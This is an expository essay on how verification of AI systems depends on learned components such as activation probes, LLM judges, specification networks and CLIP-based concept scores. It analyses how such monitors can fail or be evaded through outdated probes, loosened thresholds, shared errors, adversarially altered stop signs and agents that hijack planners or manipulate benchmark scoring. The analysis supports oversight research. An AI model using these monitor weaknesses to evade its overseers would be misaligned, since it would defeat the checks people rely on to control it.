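# The trusted base problem when verification of AI depends on learned components

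## What a trusted base is and how learned parts enter it

In computer security, a system's trusted computing base is the set of hardware and software parts that must all work correctly for the system to be secure. Engineers in the United States developed the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the armed forces wanted to keep files with different levels of secrecy on one shared computer and had to know which parts could leak secrets. The idea now matters for artificial intelligence because developers check AI systems with other trained networks. A small classifier may examine a language model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent, or a second language model may grade the first one's work. Anyone who relies on such a check also relies on the network that performs it, which may be wrong or open to manipulation.

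A verifier is the whole procedure that accepts or rejects a model, an output or an action, and the overseen model is the AI system it checks. The verifier's trusted base consists of all the parts whose failure could make its verdict false. Some of these parts may be learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The most important error is a false acceptance, in which the verifier passes a case that violates the requirement.

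### The Orange Book and the reference monitor

The usual definition of a trusted computing base comes from the Orange Book, the Pentagon's criteria for evaluating computer security. Schafer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* dates the orange cover to 15 August 1983. The Department of Defense (1985) made the criteria a standard that all its branches had to use. The glossary of that edition, part of the series of manuals known as *The Rainbow Books*, defines the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy, which is the set of rules about who may read or change what.

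Designers may leave a part out of the trusted base only if the system stays protected however that part behaves. In the best-built systems, most components can be completely untrusted. According to the glossary, correct enforcement depends both on the mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. A mistyped clearance can therefore defeat enforcement even if the mechanisms are flawless.

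Anderson's *Security Engineering* follows the definition of the National Security Agency (NSA): a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. His example is an NSA employee seen in an airport toilet selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy. NIST, the US standards institute, defines trustworthiness less absolutely in its 2022 guide to engineering secure systems, as having sufficient evidence for a claim. That definition suits trained networks better, because nobody can promise that a network will never fail. NIST also notes that trust can arise without any evidence, because there is no alternative or because nobody notices that evidence is needed. Either could easily happen when a team adds a classifier to a product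 that already works.

The conditions for a trustworthy base go back to a report that James P. Anderson's company (a different Anderson) produced for the US Air Force in 1972. It introduced the reference monitor, an abstract machine that stands between programs and data and checks each access against a list of what the user may do. The Orange Book took over the report's three requirements for any real mechanism that implements the idea:

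- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, and to be sure that the analysis and tests are complete.

*DoD STANDARD 5200.28*, a comparison of the 1983 and 1985 texts, records that the rules on design documentation replaced "tamperproof" with "tamper resistant", a weaker requirement. Under NIST's restatement, any programs that can avoid the monitor count as part of the mechanism and must meet the requirements on tampering and analysis themselves, so a gap in the monitor's coverage enlarges the trusted base.

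Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained in 1975 why a trusted base should be small. Their principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. People notice ordinary faults when something they want fails to happen, but they don't notice a fault that opens an improper access path, because they don't normally try such paths. Finding these faults requires inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is only feasible if there are few lines. More parts also create more possible interactions to check, since ten trusted parts form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other and a hundred form 4,950.

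Operating systems show how much the size of a trusted base matters. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) puts the core of Linux at about 20 million lines of code and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. seL4, a minimal core that does little beyond keeping programs apart, has about ten thousand lines. In 2009 it became the first operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof took 200,000 lines, or roughly twenty for each line of code. At that ratio a proof for Linux would take 400 million lines, and more if the effort grows faster than the code. The seL4 proofs have since grown past a million lines to cover further properties. Heiser also cites a study by his own group of known Linux compromises in the most severe category, which found that a design like seL4's would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less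 than critical.

### The learned components

Most learned components that developers use as checks work from either a model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input) or the text the model produces.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts a property such as harmful intent. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation *a*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, adds the products and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*:

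*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ > *t*

Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a frozen model holds, and in which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers later adapted them into safety monitors. Probes are attractive partly because they need little extra compute. They reuse numbers the model has already computed, whereas a text classifier has to run the whole output through another language model.

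A concept encoder is a learned map from inputs or activations to scores for concepts that people can name, such as "pedestrian on the road". A specification network is a network placed inside a formal specification to represent a concept that logic cannot state directly. A reward model is a network trained on preference data, typically people's choices between pairs of answers, to score new outputs. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output.

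Older systems could do without learned parts because people had made the difficult judgements beforehand. Somebody decided how secret each file was and labelled it, which the Orange Book calls marking. From then on, the machine only compared the label with the reader's clearance. A few lines of code can make that comparison, and mathematicians could prove theorems about systems that made it consistently. But no one has already labelled an answer as honest or a program as doing what the customer asked. The verifier must produce that label itself during the check, and often a learned component is the only practical way to do it, so the judgement now happens inside the trusted base.

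### Short code and unreadable weights

Lines of code understate the risk of a learned component. The probe above is one line of arithmetic, and a program that runs a large language model can fit in about a thousand lines. An auditor could read either in an afternoon but would learn almost nothing about which cases will pass, because that depends on the weights. A judge may have many billions of weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. Researchers can recover fragments of what a network has learned, but no one can yet translate a large network's weights into a full set of rules.

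Even a small probe is no exception. Its few thousand weights fit on a few sheets of paper, but each one multiplies an activation that has no documented meaning. Explaining why the probe raises an alarm requires explaining what those activations represent, so including the probe in the trusted base also brings in every layer of the overseen model up to the point where the probe reads.

The 1972 requirement was for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured", and small size was the practical way to meet it. For a conventional checker, completeness can mean that somebody has considered every branch of the program. A learned judge that reads a passage of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and it has no list of branches that would group them into a manageable number of cases.

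The Orange Book put systems in its lower evaluation classes when their security had been added after they were built. The trusted base spread over most of such a system, and evaluators could do little except test it. No test of something so complex is exhaustive, so a later attempt at penetration might always succeed. A verifier with a learned component is in much the same position today, because the evidence for that component is mainly test results. This doesn't justify banning the component, because the criteria required stronger assurance as the risk rose, and test results may well be enough where a wrong verdict does little harm.

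Saltzer and Schroeder also advised that systems should refuse access by default and grant it only on positive grounds, which is relevant to probes and judges. A fault in such a system tends to make it refuse too much, and somebody complains. If a system instead picks out what to refuse, its faults let things through unnoticed. A probe for harmful intent works this second way, so it passes whatever it fails to recognise.

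People who design security software for AI agents (language models that act through tools) disagree about whether learned components belong in the trusted base. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) keeps language models out of it. Its base consists of a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and a log, all of them ordinary code. Privileged actions therefore still need permission even if hostile text has taken over the planning model. The paper also argues against chains of learned parts by calculating that if each of *n* agents is right 94.3% of the time, the chain is right with probability 0.943ⁿ, or about 56% for ten agents. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error spoils the result. By contrast, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the model's weights and standing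 instructions in the base, although it treats the code that the model writes as untrusted.

Two designs between these handle the same difficulty differently. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes two language-model classifiers in its base, one filtering what reaches the agent and one approving its actions, and lists their presence there as an open problem. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places classifiers outside the base because their outputs may be wrong or influenced by an adversary. It acknowledges that some policy decisions, such as whether a piece of data is sensitive, may still depend on them. In those cases, the deterministic core enforces the outcome but does not guarantee that the classifier is right.

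For those decisions, the boundary in AOS seems misplaced. If a classifier labels a customer list as harmless and the core therefore releases it, the classifier has caused the policy to fail. A part's unreliability is a good reason to want it outside the trusted base, but it is still inside if the policy depends on it. AgentKernel's accounting is more accurate. The design without any language model does keep learned parts out, but only while written rules can express the policy, and the hard cases are those where they cannot.

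### A database change and what its approval depends on

For example, a company might use a coding agent to maintain its customer database. An employee asks the agent to delete accounts that customers closed more than seven years ago, and the agent proposes a change to the database. While the agent writes the change, a probe reads its activations and returns a score from 0 to 1 for harmful intent. A different language model, the judge, receives the request and the proposed change and grades from 0 to 10 how well the change does what the employee asked and nothing else. An ordinary written rule releases the change if the probe's score is below 0.1 and the judge's grade is at least 8. These figures are invented. A false acceptance would be a change that passes both checks but also deletes closed accounts with unpaid invoices.

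Both learned components belong to the trusted base, even though neither can release a change alone. A wrong alarm from either one blocks a sound change. A wrong pass from one leaves the other as the only barrier, which is why it matters how often the two err together. The full list of dependencies is longer:

| What the verdict depends on | How a failure could make it false | Who could influence it |
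|---|---|---|
| Weights of the coding agent | After an update, the same activations may no longer mean what the probe learned | The agent's developer; anyone who trains it further |
| Weights of the probe | A poor or altered set gives wrong scores | The team that trains the probe; anyone who can overwrite the file |
| Weights and instructions of the judge | The judge grades too leniently or against the wrong standard | The judge's supplier; the staff who write its instructions |
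| Training labels | Mislabelled examples teach the wrong distinction | Annotators; the authors of their guidelines; suppliers of data |
| Thresholds | A loose setting passes violations | Managers and engineers who want fewer false alarms |
| Preprocessing | Long changes lose their last lines, or the probe receives the wrong layer | Engineers who maintain the software; authors of the libraries it uses |
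| Link from the agent to the probe | The probe scores missing, old or substituted activations | Whoever runs the agent's servers, often a cloud company |
| The rule and the release step | A missing score counts as a pass, or the database runs a different change from the one the judge graded | Programmers; database administrators |
| Hardware | A fault or interference alters a number | Chip makers; data-centre staff |

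Much of this is familiar to any security engineer. The thresholds are like the clearances that Orange Book administrators had to enter correctly, and there will eventually be a business reason to loosen them. Training labels are less familiar because they make past work part of the trusted base. Labels from an annotator who left the company two years ago still affect today's verdict.

The coding agent is the awkward entry in the trusted base, because the company set up the verifier to avoid relying on the agent, yet the probe takes its evidence from inside the agent and the judge grades text that the agent writes. *Kairos* (2026), which applies the reference monitor requirements to AI agents, keeps the agent separate from the monitor that checks it. It treats the agent's model, tools, memory and any processes it starts as a single unit behind an isolation barrier, assumes that the unit may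 be fully hostile, and examines only the effects that would cross the barrier. Its trusted base is the barrier, the monitor and the host computer, together with an assumption that the model's supplier does not collude with the attacker. Using a probe gives up that separation to get evidence that effects alone may not provide, such as evidence of a harmful purpose behind a change that looks routine.

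### Three questions about a verdict

If the rule releases the change, the company can ask three questions about the verdict, and a good answer to one does little to settle the others.

**Did the intended check run?** The current versions of the probe and the judge should have examined this exact change, and the change should have had no way to bypass them. The old requirements on tampering and coverage apply here almost unchanged, and designers can meet them without understanding the networks. *Kairos* guarantees that every effect leaving the isolated environment goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees don't depend on how the monitor decides, so they would hold even for a monitor that approved everything. Hardware attestation also helps answer this question by providing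 signed evidence of what software ran on which machine.

**Did the machine compute it correctly?** The weights and input determine the correct result, but a faulty library or chip can produce a different one. Small differences matter when a score is near a threshold. Two kinds of chip that round differently might return 0.0999 and 0.1001, and the change would be released only with the first score. The company can repeat the computation elsewhere and compare the results. It can also prove that parts made of ordinary code, such as the rule, are correct, using a proof assistant whose small kernel checks each step. Such a proof, like the one for Heiser's seL4, shows that the code matches its specification but doesn't check whether the specification is right.

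**Does the check measure the property people care about?** Repeating the computation can't settle this, since a probe that has learned the wrong thing will return the same wrong score every time. High test scores can also mislead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for agents, cites a detector with an AUC of .998, meaning that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 998 times in 1,000. The audit warns that even this score may not show that the detector identifies malicious content. If all the malicious examples in a test came from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a probe could earn that score by recognising the source. The audit also mentions a critic model that predicted well, with a comparable score of .94, but whose interventions could lower an agent's success rate. A separate problem it raises is that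 monitors become outdated when developers update the underlying model, so evidence that a monitor measures the right property may not hold after an update.

Some designers leave this question open on purpose. *BenchShield* (2026) is a system for protecting the scoring of AI agents from manipulation by those agents. Its trusted base is carefully bounded and contains the host computer and the components that validate, record and isolate each run. The system relies on the scoring procedure only when it runs within a fixed boundary and on validated inputs, and does not claim that the procedure perfectly captures what people intended.

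The company can also use these questions to find the source of a failure. Suppose the released change deleted the accounts with unpaid invoices. If the records show that an outdated probe was running, or that the database executed a later draft, the intended check did not take place, and the company has to fix its deployment and access control. If a second machine returns a different score for the same input, the fault is in the computation. If the right versions ran and every number reproduces, the probe and the judge behaved as their training and instructions led them to. The company then has to re-examine the labels, instructions and thresholds, or check for unpaid invoices another way, and here a database query would be enough.

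## Proofs whose specifications contain neural networks

Formal verification proves properties of programs and circuits mathematically. Testing covers a finite number of inputs, while a formal verifier for neural networks tries to show that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has ever collected. To do this, the verifier needs the property as a formula. This is an obstacle when the property involves something like a stop sign, because a camera image contains only pixels and has no field that records whether a stop sign is present.

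Some properties are easy to write down. For example, robustness to small changes requires the network *f* to assign the same class to every image *x* within distance ε of a given image *x*₀.

*d*(*x*₀, *x*) ≤ ε implies *f*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*)

Anyone can write this specification without knowing what the image shows. But to specify "brake when there is a stop sign", someone would have to state which combinations of pixel values make up a stop sign, at every distance and angle and in every light. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could write such a formula would not need machine learning, because they could program a detector directly from it.

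In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed avoiding the difficulty by specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving, and leaving the vision component without an exact specification. This suits distances, which sensors can measure. The equivalent rule for stop signs is that the car halts wherever a sign stands. To prove that, a verifier needs a model of the world that includes where signs stand and how each one looks to the camera. This moves the difficulty into the model of the world, and Seshia and colleagues list such models as an unsolved challenge.

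### A network in place of a definition

Xie and colleagues train a second network, *g*, to recognise stop signs, and use its output wherever the formula needs the concept:

if *g*(*x*) = yes, then *f*(*x*) = decelerate

Here *f* is the overseen model, which receives pictures from the front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and *g* is the specification network. The rule now refers only to the inputs and outputs of two networks, which existing solvers can handle. The notation for such rules, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL), follows Hoare logic, a standard way of stating what a program must do. A NESAL property consists of a condition on the inputs, a list of computations and a condition on the results:

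{*x*₁ = *x*₂}  *y*₁ ← *f*(*x*₁) ∧ *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*₂)  {*y*₂ = yes → *y*₁ = decelerate}

This property requires *f* to output "decelerate" whenever both networks receive the same image and *g* outputs yes. A property may contain several specification networks, and they need not be detectors. One could be an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Autoencoders reproduce unfamiliar inputs badly, so a property can exclude images with a large reproduction error to cover only those that resemble the training data.

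With this step *g* joins the trusted base. In the theorem, "stop sign" means whatever makes *g* output yes.

### From two networks to one formula

The translation gives every neuron its own variable. Most networks of this type use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a neuron with output *X* that receives *X*₁ to *X*ₙ from the layer before, the formula states:

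*Y* = *w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ, with *X* = 0 if *Y* ≤ 0 and *X* = *Y* if *Y* > 0

Joining these statements for all neurons of *f* gives a formula φ_f, which is true exactly when the variables hold the values that *f* would compute. The same procedure turns *g* into φ_g. The condition to prove is then

ψ = (φ_pre ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → φ_post

where φ_pre and φ_post are the two conditions in braces. At this level nothing distinguishes the neurons of *g* from those of *f*.

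A constraint solver then searches for values that make the negation ¬ψ true. Such values would describe a counterexample, an image for which *g* outputs yes and *f* outputs something other than "decelerate". If the solver finds them, the values of the input neurons' variables give the image. If it proves that none exist, *f* has the property for every possible input. Theorem 1 in the preprint has a misprint in this condition. It says that *f* satisfies the property when ¬ψ is satisfiable, but the rest of the paper makes clear that the word should be *un*satisfiable.

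A toy example with invented numbers shows the procedure. Suppose an image is a single number *x* between 0 and 1, its redness. *g* computes ReLU(2*x* − 1) and outputs yes if the result exceeds 0.2, while *f* computes ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and decelerates if the result exceeds 0.05. A counterexample needs *x* > 0.6, so that *g* outputs yes, and *x* ≤ 0.55, so that *f* does not decelerate. No number satisfies both, which proves that *f* decelerates whenever *g* outputs yes. But a faded stop sign with a redness of 0.5 triggers neither network, so a car using the verified *f* would drive past it without decelerating.

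Real cases are harder because each ReLU neuron has two branches. Sixty hidden neurons can produce up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸, although a solver can usually rule out many at once. Xie and colleagues used Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, and extended it to accept several networks in one query. The result therefore also depends on Marabou being correct, which Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have addressed with a separate checker for its proofs.

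### What the solver proved and refuted

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten classes from a German collection of traffic signs. They didn't include the braking rule itself. Xie and colleagues tested three simpler properties:

- If *g* detects class *c*, then *f* outputs *c*.
- If an autoencoder reproduces the image well and *f* outputs *c*, then *f* does so with high confidence.
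- Two separately trained networks give the same outputs to within a small error.

Two datasets, various settings and five repetitions with different networks gave 2,200 tasks in total. Each task ran on a laptop processor with a time limit of half an hour.

The networks were very small. For the first property on traffic signs, the researchers shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels. The overseen network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and *g* had three hidden layers of five.

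On MNIST, the solver ran out of time on one benchmark and found counterexamples to all the others. On traffic signs, it proved the first property for every network and refuted every instance of the second and third. In total, it produced 50 proofs in 2,200 tasks, or about 2%. Refutations were expected because the networks had not been trained to satisfy the properties.

The preprint attributes the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the images. The conference version, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is more specific. The researchers believe that the property was "vacuously true" because *g* did not detect the class. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if *g* never outputs yes, every network passes, including one with random weights. If they are right about the cause, no proof in the experiments establishes anything about *f*.

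Neither version reports the accuracy of *g* for any property. The traffic-sign collection includes 12,630 test images, and running *g* on the relevant ones would have revealed a detector that never outputs yes. The solver can also check for this by searching for any image that makes *g* output yes. That search should precede every proof of this kind, but it is a weak test, because *g* can pass it with a single image of random noise.

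The refutations were more informative. When Xie and colleagues tested the confidence property without the autoencoder, the counterexamples looked like random noise, but with it they looked much more like digits. A person can examine a counterexample and judge whether it reveals a real fault, so when the result is a refutation, a poor specification network mostly wastes time. A proof produces no image to examine, so an error in *g* can go unnoticed.

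Size is still the main practical limit. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) concludes from tests with Marabou that methods based on such solvers cannot scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the mainstream specification language for network verifiers also cannot express properties that involve more than one network. Using a specification network therefore requires modified tools, which add code to the trusted base that fewer people have examined.

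### What a proof is worth

Suppose that *g* works reasonably well and the solver has proved the braking rule. Take an image that shows a real stop sign and for which *f* fails to decelerate. If *g* had output yes for this image, it would be a counterexample, and the proof excludes those. So *g* must have missed the sign. Every failure of *f* on a real sign is also a miss by *g*, which gives

P(sign and *f* fails) ≤ P(sign and *g* misses)

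Cheng, Huang and colleagues had published essentially this bound for a related method in their 2020 paper *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They write γ for the probability on the right-hand side and conclude that a proof holds only with probability 1 − γ.

Suppose *g* misses 10 of 1,000 images of real stop signs. The proof guarantees that *f* decelerates for the other 990, so *f* fails on at most 10. Estimates for future signs from the same roads also carry sampling error. With 10 misses in 1,000, we can be 95% confident that *g* misses fewer than about 1.7% of signs, and the same limit applies to *f*.

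False alarms by *g* don't weaken the bound, but they make the proof harder to obtain, because *f* must also brake for anything *g* misclassifies as a sign. The rule also permits needless braking. A network that always outputs "decelerate" satisfies it with any *g*, so a second property must exclude such networks.

The proof is worthwhile when many networks share one specification. For one network and one set of images, testing *f* directly is easier and gives a result at least as favourable. Anyone with 1,000 labelled images could run *f* on them and count its failures, and the count would never exceed 10, because *f* fails only on images that *g* misses. With many networks, a team can measure *g* once, thoroughly, on images that are expensive to collect, such as signs in snow or at night. Each new version of *f* then needs a new proof but no new images, and the bound applies on any roads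 where somebody has measured *g*.

How much a proof guarantees depends heavily on the choice of *g*:

| Specification network *g* | When the proof succeeds | Guarantee for 1,000 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Never outputs yes | For any *f* | None; *f* may fail 1,000 times |
| Copies the decisions of *f*, which misses 40 signs | Always | At most 40 failures, as a test of *f* would have shown |
| Separately trained, misses 10 signs | If *f* decelerates for every image that makes *g* output yes, even a meaningless one | At most 10 failures |
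| Perfect | If *f* decelerates for every sign | No failures |

In the second row, *f* and *g* share all their errors. The inequality still holds, but the proof would have succeeded however bad *f* was. Sharing only some errors has a similar effect. If neither network responds to signs at night, the solver finds no disagreement there, and the proof succeeds without revealing the problem.

The bound also doesn't help against an adversary. A miss rate of 10 in 1,000 describes signs on ordinary roads, whereas an attacker who can alter a sign chooses the image. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which researchers altered stop signs so that vision models classified them as speed-limit signs. If even one such image defeats *f*, the attacker can use it every time. The proof implies that *g* misses any sign that defeats *f*,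 so the probability that *g* misses the attacker's sign is 1, and the inequality only limits the failure rate of *f* to 100%. The attacker doesn't need to know that *g* exists. Since *g* is used only in the verification, it offers no protection on the road either.

### Where the specification network should come from

Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train *g* on a different dataset from *f*, to avoid systematic errors, and recommend a different architecture as well. Once the proof has succeeded, however, *f* cannot fail on a sign unless *g* fails too, so their errors are as far from independent as they can be, and the bound depends only on the miss rate of *g*. It would therefore be wrong to multiply two miss rates of 1% and conclude that both networks miss only one sign in 10,000.

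Different data helps earlier, while the solver is still searching. If *f* was trained only on daytime photographs and *g* was also trained on night-time ones, *g* will output yes for some dark images that *f* misses, and the solver can find them. The advice therefore makes an attempted proof more likely to expose the faults of *f*. It helps less with errors that come from the images themselves, since no choice of data or architecture can recover a sign that is no longer visible at 16 by 16 pixels. The experiments also didn't fully follow the advice, since both networks in the MNIST tests of the first property had three hidden layers of ten neurons.

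Independence makes proofs harder, because separately trained networks tend to disagree on some possible images. In all 100 tasks that tested whether two such networks agree to within a small error, the solver found an image on which they did not. A developer facing a deadline will be tempted to choose a *g* that rarely outputs yes, or one that imitates *f*, because either makes the proof easier.

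That is a good argument for Xie and colleagues' suggestion that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, supply specification networks as references. Developers could no longer choose a convenient *g*, and one careful measurement would serve the whole industry. But if the regulator publishes *g*, developers can train *f* to imitate it, and every certified car may then miss the same things *g* does. An attacker would also have one public network to study instead of many private ones. If the regulator keeps *g* secret, it has to run the proof for developers.

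A more mundane obstacle is that the rule feeds the same image to both networks, so *g* must accept each manufacturer's camera format, or the conversion becomes part of both the formula and the trusted base. The regulator also couldn't use its best detector, which would be far too large for the solver. The guarantee would depend on the miss rates of whatever network the regulator supplied, in different weather, lighting and countries, and the regulator would have to publish those rates too.

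### Concepts taken from CLIP

One way to handle large networks is to analyse only their last layers. Cheng and colleagues did this with a network developed by Audi, which computes the next point a car should drive to from camera images. They trained a small detector for each concept, such as "the road bends to the right", on the values of neurons close to the output. The solver could then ignore the millions of neurons before that point. They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, provided the neuron values stay within the range that the training images produced. A monitor has to check this condition while the car is driving.

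They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight ahead on such a bend. For some concepts, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the detector performed little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network's last layers no longer contain information the network doesn't need, so a detector placed there can't recover it.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) also works in the late layers, but it takes its concepts from OpenAI's CLIP model instead of training a detector for each one. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder produces an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers in the version used here. Training moved the embeddings of images and their captions close together, so the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a metallic object" can stand for the concept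 "metallic".

Their specification language, Con-spec, is built on the strength predicate, which compares two concepts in the same image. The predicate wheels > ears is true if the image scores higher for wheels than for ears. A typical specification is

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

Whenever the classifier outputs "truck", wheels should be more strongly present than ears. This tests whether the classifier's answer is based on the right concepts. To score a concept, Mangal and colleagues average the text embeddings of many captions that mention it into a vector *q*. The score of an image with embedding *z* is the cosine of the angle between *z* and *q*, (*z* · *q*) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*q*‖).

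CLIP's image encoder is too large for a solver, so they replace it with an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. The overseen model, an image classifier called ResNet18, turns each image into 512 numbers *w* of its own, and a single linear layer turns those into scores for ten classes. The map predicts CLIP's embedding from the classifier's:

*z* = *Mw* + *d*

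The map has 262,656 parameters, fitted on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images labeled with 18 attributes, including wheels. On test images the map achieved an *R*² of 0.786, which leaves about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained.

The solver now needs to search only over *w*. It looks in a chosen region for values that make "truck" the winning class and give ears a higher score than wheels. The length ‖*z*‖ appears in both scores and cancels out, so all the constraints are linear, and each query takes a few seconds at most.

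Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to this way of scoring concepts, so they tested the scores. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if annotators marked it in more than 70% of the class's training images. Pairing the six relevant concepts for trucks with the 12 irrelevant ones gives 72 predicates, such as wheels > wings, and the ten classes together give 522. They then measured how often each predicate held on test images of its class. For trucks the rates were consistently high, except for predicates involving the concept "text". They gave the solver only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images.

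This test checks whether truck images score high for wheels, so a scoring method that only recognised trucks, and gave them all a high score for wheels, would pass perfectly. A sharper test would compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels, which RIVAL10's labels for individual images would allow.

One of the paper's examples suggests the concern is real. The classifier mistook a picture of a plane for a ship. CLIP's image encoder led to the right answer, but the embedding that the map computed from the classifier's encoding was also classified as a ship. Because the map starts from the overseen model's encoding, it can reproduce that model's errors, which is the problem Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid by using separate training data.

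The proofs covered very little. Every specification held in only three regions, two for trucks and one for cars, and each had shrunk to the encoding of a single image. Larger regions contained violations, many of which the researchers attribute to noise, meaning combinations of numbers that no real image would produce. When they applied the method to CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case.

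Each step of the method adds something to the trusted base:

- The choice of predicates adds the annotators' labels and the 70% cut-off.
- The definition of concepts adds CLIP's text encoder and the wording of the captions, each of which gives a slightly different embedding.
- The affine map adds its parameters, the images used to fit it and CLIP's image encoder, whose outputs it learned to predict.
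- The restriction to late layers adds the overseen model's earlier layers, as a probe does.
- The validation adds the test images and the 95% threshold.
- The search adds the solver and the images that determine the edges of the region.

Xie and colleagues add one specification network to the trusted base, and people can count its misses. Mangal and colleagues add two encoders and a map. The errors of these components are harder to express as a single number because a predicate compares two scores, both of which may be wrong.

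Later work has used the map mainly to find faults and explain behaviour, where an imperfect concept score matters less. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) applies it to debugging and runtime checks. *CAFD* (2026), a fault-detection method, uses a similar map to retrieve the ten most relevant concepts for each unlabelled test image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adds a second map, from CLIP's embeddings back to the vision model's.

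### Activation patterns as specifications

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) build the specification from the overseen model's own neurons instead of a second network. They do this because ordinary robustness proofs cover only a small neighbourhood around each known image. In a leading verification competition, the largest neighbourhood allowed each pixel of an MNIST image to change by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so proofs about the neighbourhoods of all the training images would cover none of the test images.

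Images of the same digit do tend to switch the same neurons on and off. The researchers record which neurons are active for each training image of, say, the digit 1. With a parameter δ of 0.99, the pattern for that digit includes every neuron that is on for at least 99% of these images and every neuron that is off for at least 99%. A new image follows the pattern if all the included neurons are in the expected state. Lowering δ brings more neurons into the pattern and makes it stricter. Of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, the numbers that follow the pattern are:

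| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network outputs 1 for every input that follows the pattern. The network has four layers of 256 neurons, which makes it far larger than those of Xie and colleagues. Fixing the states of many neurons helps the solver because each fixed neuron leaves it one branch to check instead of two. The researchers also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits at this setting. At δ = 1.00, they could construct such an image for any pair of digits.

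Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST, but the proof covers only the relation between the network's inner neurons and its output. The claim that images with this pattern show a 1 depends on the test images, just as the meaning of "stop sign" depended on the accuracy of *g*. If someone altered a picture of a 7 until it followed the pattern, the network would output 1, and that output would be correct under the specification. No test image of another digit followed the pattern, but none of those images had been chosen to cause an error. As with a probe, each new version of the model needs a new pattern and new measurements.

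In some fields, an older program can replace the learned concept. Chaudhary and colleagues study networks that choose the quality of streamed video or regulate traffic on a computer network, jobs that conventional algorithms used to do. They collect recorded decisions from several such algorithms and look for conditions under which all of them avoid certain options. From these they derive rules that engineers can read and a verifier can check, each with a range for every input and a list of permitted outputs. They treat the rules as guidance, since developers adopt the networks to outperform the old algorithms, and the rules don't cover situations missing from the recorded decisions. This approach doesn't extend to stop signs, because no conventional program recognises them well enough.

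## Concept encoders and how stable their concepts are

The concept scores in Con-spec were part of a formal proof, but a verifier can also use a concept encoder without a proof. For example, a rule might reject every answer that scores above 0.5 for "medical advice". This rule works only if the score reflects whether the answer contains medical advice. It can fail because the score never measured that concept, or because a small change to the input changes the score without changing whether the concept is present.

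### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, decides in two steps. A network *f* turns the input *x* into scores between 0 and 1 for a fixed list of concepts, and a simpler function *g* computes the decision from those scores alone:

*x* → *c* = *f*(*x*) → decision = *g*(*c*)

Many experiments use a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with visual attributes such as beak shape. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) uses 15 of the species. An image network reduces each photograph to 512 numbers, a linear layer turns these into scores for 312 attributes, and another linear layer turns the attributes into a score for each species. Training rewards the model for matching both the annotated attributes and the species. Afterwards, a person can read which attributes led to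 the answer "albatross", correct one of them and see whether the answer changes.

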